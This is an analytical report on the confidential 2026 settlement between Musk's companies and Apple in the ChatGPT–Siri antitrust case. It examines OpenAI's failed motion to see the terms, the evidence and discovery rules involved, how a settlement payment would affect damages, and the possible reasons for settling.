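Katz reported on the afternoon of Monday 14 September, the day Apple left the case, that OpenAI wanted access to the agreement. On Tuesday, OpenAI's lawyers filed an emergency motion asking Judge Pittman for the details. They argued that the terms might undermine the antitrust claims SpaceXAI was still pursuing against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. MacDailyNews' *Judge blocks OpenAI from seeing Apple’s confidential settlement* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not a party to the agreement and said it did not know the terms, so its argument was partly guesswork.

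Monday's request may have been informal. A party must try to get material directly from the other side before asking a federal judge to compel disclosure, so OpenAI's lawyers probably approached the lawyers for Apple and Musk's companies first.

OpenAI had reason to hurry because discovery had already closed and it was preparing to ask for summary judgment, while the Fort Worth court normally gives the other side 21 days to answer a motion. MacDailyNews mentioned January as a possible trial date, so the original October date was probably no longer in effect.

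MacDailyNews did not mention any reply from Apple or Musk's companies to OpenAI's motion. The companies had at most about two days to file one before Pittman ruled. They probably opposed the motion, since they had agreed to keep the terms confidential and Apple was by then suing OpenAI.

### The order for a copy

Before deciding the motion, Pittman ordered Musk's companies and Apple to give him a copy of the settlement for in camera review, as Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reported. He would read it privately, without showing it to OpenAI. Judges often do this when one party wants to keep a document confidential and the other cannot explain why it matters without reading it. The order also made clear that "resolved" in Monday's filing meant there was a written settlement.

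AppleInsider's 16 September report of this order was misleading. It said the judge was "demanding to be told what's going on", and the title of its web page said he was compelling Musk to explain the request to dismiss the case against Apple. Law360 reported only an order to hand over a document, and the order applied to Apple too. Pittman had granted the dismissal two days earlier, so Musk had no pending request to explain. Pittman might not have learned much about motive from the settlement either, because contracts usually set out what each side will do and often leave out why it agreed.

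### The refusal

Pittman read the agreement and refused to let OpenAI see it. He found that it contained no information "relevant to the issues to be decided at summary judgment or trial", according to MacDailyNews. He also emphasised the courts' long-standing preference for keeping settlements confidential, which encourages parties to settle. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* also reported that the court found the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI.

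Pittman probably denied OpenAI's motion on Thursday 17 September, the date given in DoNews' *美法官驳回OpenAI动议，苹果无需公开与SpaceXAI和解协议* (2026), a short item on a Chinese news site. The item is weak evidence by itself, because an AI model generated the text and reversed the parties, describing the lawsuit as OpenAI's case against SpaceXAI. But the site posted it at 10:50 a.m. on 18 September. If that was Beijing time, it was still the evening of the 17th in Fort Worth, so Pittman must already have ruled. AppleInsider also reported the ruling on the 18th, two days after reporting the order for a copy.

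DoNews added that OpenAI had questioned the motive for the settlement. OpenAI may well have done so, but Law360 and MacDailyNews said its argument was about the terms and their effect on the remaining claims. Neither reported any finding by Pittman on why the companies settled.

OpenAI did get extra time to prepare its motion for summary judgment. It has few ways to challenge the refusal before the case ends, because parties can rarely appeal a discovery ruling before final judgment.

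### Why OpenAI wanted the terms

OpenAI was still a defendant, so it had good reason to worry about what Apple might have promised in the settlement. Until September, both companies had an interest in denying that their contract was exclusive. Apple's staff negotiated the ChatGPT integration with OpenAI, so both sides would probably want their testimony at trial. If the settlement gave Apple a reason to help Musk's companies, OpenAI would want jurors to know that when they heard from an Apple witness.

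In an extreme version of this arrangement, the settling defendant gets some of its money back if the plaintiff wins against the others. Lawyers call this a Mary Carter agreement, after a paint company in a Florida case from the 1960s. The Texas Supreme Court banned such agreements in 1992 because they can turn a defendant into the plaintiff's secret ally. That ban does not directly govern a federal antitrust claim. Apple was also leaving the case, while the settling defendant in a classic Mary Carter agreement stays for the trial. But a secret financial stake in the outcome would raise the same concern about Apple's witnesses.

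A promise to cooperate is more common. In antitrust cases with several defendants, the first to settle often agrees to supply documents or witnesses for use against the rest. Documents would have been less useful here because discovery was over. Witnesses could still matter because Apple's senior executives are mostly in California, and a federal court can generally compel people to attend a trial only if they live or work within 100 miles or in the same state. Apple would have had good reason to send some of them to Fort Worth to defend the company, but after the settlement it could decline to. If it had promised to send witnesses for Musk's companies, OpenAI would have wanted to prepare for them and to tell the jury about the promise. Without live witnesses, the parties could still use Apple employees' deposition testimony.

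OpenAI might also have hoped to find a statement about whether the ChatGPT agreement was exclusive. If Musk's companies had accepted in the settlement that it was not, they would have conceded a central point in their case against OpenAI. A statement by Apple that the agreement had been exclusive in practice would have hurt OpenAI, but Apple had little reason to sign one because it might have encouraged other chatbot makers to sue. Settlements more often include a denial of wrongdoing.

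### The rules on disclosure and evidence

Whether OpenAI could read the agreement and whether it could show it to a jury were separate questions, under different rules.

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs discovery, lets a party obtain non-privileged material that is relevant to any party's claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Proportionality depends on factors such as the importance of the material, the amount of money at stake and the burden of producing it. In the May order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, magistrate judge Hal Ray quoted an earlier decision under which a document can be relevant without proving or disproving anything by itself. He also put the burden on the party resisting disclosure to show that a request was improper, so the party asking has a fairly low bar to meet.

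OpenAI had a harder task in September because the discovery deadline had passed, and a party that wants to reopen discovery normally has to show good cause. OpenAI could argue that it had not been slow, since the agreement did not yet exist in July. But it still had to persuade Pittman that reading the agreement would make a difference.

Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars parties from using a settlement to prove or disprove a disputed claim, or to show how much the claim is worth. Courts generally apply this to a settlement with a former co-defendant over the same dispute. OpenAI therefore could not tell jurors that Musk's companies had let Apple go because their case was weak, nor could Musk's companies use any payment by Apple as proof that the ChatGPT deal was illegal. X Corp. and xAI had demanded a jury trial in their complaint, and jurors might easily draw either conclusion.

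The rule has exceptions for other uses, such as showing that a witness is biased. It does not make settlements secret, and Rule 26 allows discovery of information that would not be admissible at trial. OpenAI could therefore ask to read the agreement even if it could never show most of it to a jury.

If the agreement had included a concession by Musk's companies that the contract was not exclusive, Rule 408 would probably have prevented OpenAI from using it to disprove their claim. The rule also prevents a party from using a statement made in settlement talks to show that a witness previously said something different. A cooperation clause would have been easier to use, because it could show why an Apple witness might favour the plaintiffs.

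### What a payment by Apple would mean for OpenAI

OpenAI also had a financial interest in the terms. If it lost, a payment by Apple would reduce the damages OpenAI owed, and the size of the reduction would depend on whether the court subtracted the payment before or after tripling the damages.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a jury found the ChatGPT integration had cost Musk's companies $1 billion, and that Apple had paid $300 million to settle. The judge would triple the jury's figure to $3 billion. If he subtracted Apple's payment after tripling, OpenAI would owe $2.7 billion. If he subtracted it before tripling, OpenAI would owe three times $700 million, or $2.1 billion.

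Federal appeals courts have favoured subtracting the payment after tripling the damages. The Fourth Circuit did so in *Burlington Industries v. Milliken* (1982), for example. The Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind Pittman, appears to follow the same rule, so OpenAI would probably owe $2.7 billion in this example. Subtracting first would reduce what OpenAI owes by three dollars for every dollar Apple paid. Plaintiffs would then have less reason to settle, since Musk's companies would collect $2.4 billion in total, including Apple's payment, when they could have collected $3 billion by refusing.

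OpenAI could not make Apple pay a share of the remaining $2.7 billion under antitrust law. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a concrete company accused of fixing prices wanted its alleged partners to contribute to any damages. The US Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law gave it no such right and that judges could not create one. That decision binds Pittman's court. A defendant that settles early for a small sum can therefore leave the others to pay nearly all the damages. If Apple had paid nothing, OpenAI would face the full $3 billion in the example.

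Companies can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how to divide any damages. The contract behind the ChatGPT integration might also require one company to cover some of the other's legal losses. It is not publicly known whether Apple and OpenAI had made either arrangement.

The calculation would be harder if Apple had given Musk's companies something other than cash, such as a commercial deal. The judge would have to decide whether that counted as compensation for the same injury and, if so, what it was worth. The companies might also have settled other disputes in the same document, in which case only part of any payment might count.

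None of this gave OpenAI a strong argument for seeing the agreement in September. The deduction matters only if the plaintiffs win damages, and the judge can make it after the verdict. Jurors don't need to know about it. Courts also don't tell jurors that damages will be tripled, because they might lower their award to compensate. If OpenAI loses at trial, it can ask again for the settlement amount. Knowing the amount earlier would have helped OpenAI decide how much to offer in its own settlement, but that is not an issue for a jury.

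### What the ruling reveals about the terms

Pittman's ruling is the best public evidence of what the agreement contains, because he is the only person outside the settling companies known to have read it. The ruling is strongest as evidence that the agreement has no terms directly concerning OpenAI. If Apple had promised to help Musk's companies at trial, or would receive money if they won, that would affect whether jurors should believe Apple's witnesses, and Pittman would have had difficulty calling it irrelevant.

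The settlement is also unlikely to contain a statement about exclusivity. In May, Ray found documents about possible exclusivity clauses relevant even when they concerned Apple's deal with Google, and a statement about OpenAI's own contract would have been closer to the main dispute. The comparison is inexact because Ray ruled while discovery was still open and Pittman may have applied a stricter test. Pittman may also have thought that Rule 408 made such a statement useless at trial, but then he would more naturally have called it inadmissible than irrelevant.

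In a comment below its report, MacDailyNews wrote that the judge had found nothing to help "ChatGPT's case". That is true, but his finding was also good for OpenAI, because an agreement with nothing relevant in it should also contain nothing that Musk's companies could use against OpenAI.

The ruling is much weaker evidence about whether Apple paid anything. The words MacDailyNews quoted cover only what the court must decide at summary judgment or trial, and a payment from Apple would be deducted from any damages OpenAI owed only after that stage. Pittman could therefore have read an agreement with a very large payment and still found nothing relevant. His emphasis on confidentiality fits an agreement with or without a payment equally well. The amount paid is often what companies most want to hide, but courts also protect agreements that include no payment.

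It is harder to tell from the ruling whether the agreement included commercial terms. A promise to feature X or Grok more prominently in the App Store would have little bearing on whether Apple and OpenAI had broken the law in 2024. A promise to let Siri use Grok would be more relevant to the case, because it would weaken the argument for an injunction. The ruling is therefore some evidence that Apple made no promise about Siri, but it doesn't rule one out. Even if there was such a promise, Pittman may have seen the remaining case as mainly about past losses, or thought that OpenAI could raise the point once any change to Siri became public.

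Pittman also had to judge the agreement's relevance without hearing OpenAI's lawyers discuss its wording. They know the ChatGPT contract in detail and might have noticed a connection that he missed. Any in camera review has this weakness, although Pittman had by then overseen the case for about a year.

The quick refusal does not show how much the agreement contained. Pittman could have quickly dismissed it as irrelevant if each side had only promised to stop fighting and pay its own lawyers, but also if it had included a one-paragraph promise to pay, for example, $300 million.

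## Explanations offered for the settlement, September to December 2026

In a limited search of English-language coverage up to early December 2026, I found no one inside or outside the companies who claimed to know why X Corp and SpaceXAI settled with Apple. The search did not cover Musk's posts on X, Apple's annual report or SpaceX's securities filings, which may contain an explanation. Musk's posts are the most likely place to find one, since he first accused Apple of favouring OpenAI in a post on X.

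Securities filings would probably reveal less. US rules let a company leave a lawsuit out of its list of legal proceedings if the suit mainly seeks damages and the amount at stake is no more than 10 percent of the company's current assets (cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year). Apple has had roughly $150 billion in current assets in recent years, so it could have paid Musk's companies several billion dollars without listing the case. SpaceX is much smaller, and a payment of that size would be easier to see in its accounts. A promise about the App Store or Siri might not appear in either company's filings, and neither company would have to explain why it settled.

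### Remarks and open questions

Some of the September coverage commented on the settlement without explaining it. Kitson noted that it coincided with the launch of the new Siri, and Qureshi noted that the court papers did not mention payment or concessions, but neither suggested a motive. AppleInsider mentioned "unanswered questions" in its summary of the filing. Katz asked how the settlement would affect the case against OpenAI.

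OpenAI came closest to offering an explanation, in the emergency motion that Law360 reported. Its lawyers suspected that the settlement terms undermined the remaining claims. If they did, that would have been a drawback of settling for Musk's companies, not a reason to do it. Judge Pittman's ruling of 17 September, which Mendes (2026) reported that evening in *Judge rejects OpenAI’s bid to see X’s confidential settlement with Apple*, also makes such damage unlikely.

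The search found no named person who said that Apple had paid Musk's companies or promised them better treatment in the App Store. It also found no one who attributed the settlement to a shared interest in opposing OpenAI, the burden of discovery, a loss of confidence in the case, or SpaceX's need for Apple's cooperation on satellite and mobile service.

### The launch of the new Siri

The coincidence Kitson noticed between the settlement and the release of iOS 27 is weak evidence that the two were connected. Musk's companies had known about Apple's agreement with Google since at least April, so they learned little new from the release about Apple's freedom to use other suppliers. Apple also releases a new iPhone operating system every September. The lawyers faced a separate deadline, because OpenAI was about to ask for summary judgment.

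In June, Mendes (2026), in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*, reported that the new Siri app in iOS 27 would answer questions itself by default but let users quickly switch to ChatGPT at any time. If Apple kept this design in the September release, Musk's companies could still complain that Apple was giving a prominent place to their largest competitor.

But the change of default may have hurt X Corp and xAI's case in another way. They had accused Apple of making ChatGPT the "answer engine" of the iPhone. If Siri answers more questions itself, with help from Gemini, it relies less on ChatGPT, so the place Grok was missing out on would be worth less in future. This would mainly weaken their argument for an injunction.

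### Grok and Siri

X Corp and xAI said in their complaint that xAI had "sought an integration" of Grok with Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, and that Apple had refused, according to MacRumors. The search found no claim that Apple had since agreed to an integration as part of the settlement. A brief check also found no report that Grok had been added to Siri.

Apple might need more than three months to build and release such a feature, so it could have promised to add Grok even if Grok was still missing in early December. If Grok did arrive, Apple might have added it without any promise, since MacRumors reported that Apple was already planning in 2025 to work with other chatbots. European regulators could also try to use the Digital Markets Act to make Apple open Siri to rivals, but that seemed unlikely to happen soon. Constantin reported that the European Commission had concluded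 in April that the law suited the rise of AI and did not need amending.

### ChatGPT's poor results in Siri

The most useful later evidence is about the strength of the case. Nine days after the settlement, MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) described court papers in which OpenAI complained of disappointing results from the ChatGPT integration. Apple had added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024, but users had to take several steps to turn it on.

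The plaintiffs' argument about prompts is weaker if few people turned on Siri's ChatGPT feature, because Siri then sent OpenAI fewer prompts than the complaint suggested, and Grok lost less by not receiving them. Users would presumably have had to take the same steps to turn on Grok if Apple had integrated it too. The need to opt in also fits badly with the claim that iPhone users had "no choice but to use ChatGPT".

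OpenAI was still a defendant, so it had an obvious interest in making the integration look unimportant. But it does not seem to have invented its complaint about the integration's performance for the Texas case. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) reported that the deal was already known to have gone so badly that OpenAI had considered suing Apple.

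But "underperforming" is relative to OpenAI's hopes, which were probably high for a feature on so many iPhones. The integration could have disappointed OpenAI and still brought it many prompts. The plaintiffs could also argue that a better-designed integration would have been worth much more to Grok, although it would be hard to value a product that Apple never built.

Musk's companies may have known about the poor results before they settled. The weekly "integration reports" that Apple had to produce during discovery may have included usage figures. But low usage would have weakened their claims against OpenAI as much as those against Apple, and they dropped only the claims against Apple. Doubts about the evidence therefore cannot fully explain the settlement unless Musk's companies had a separate reason to keep suing OpenAI.
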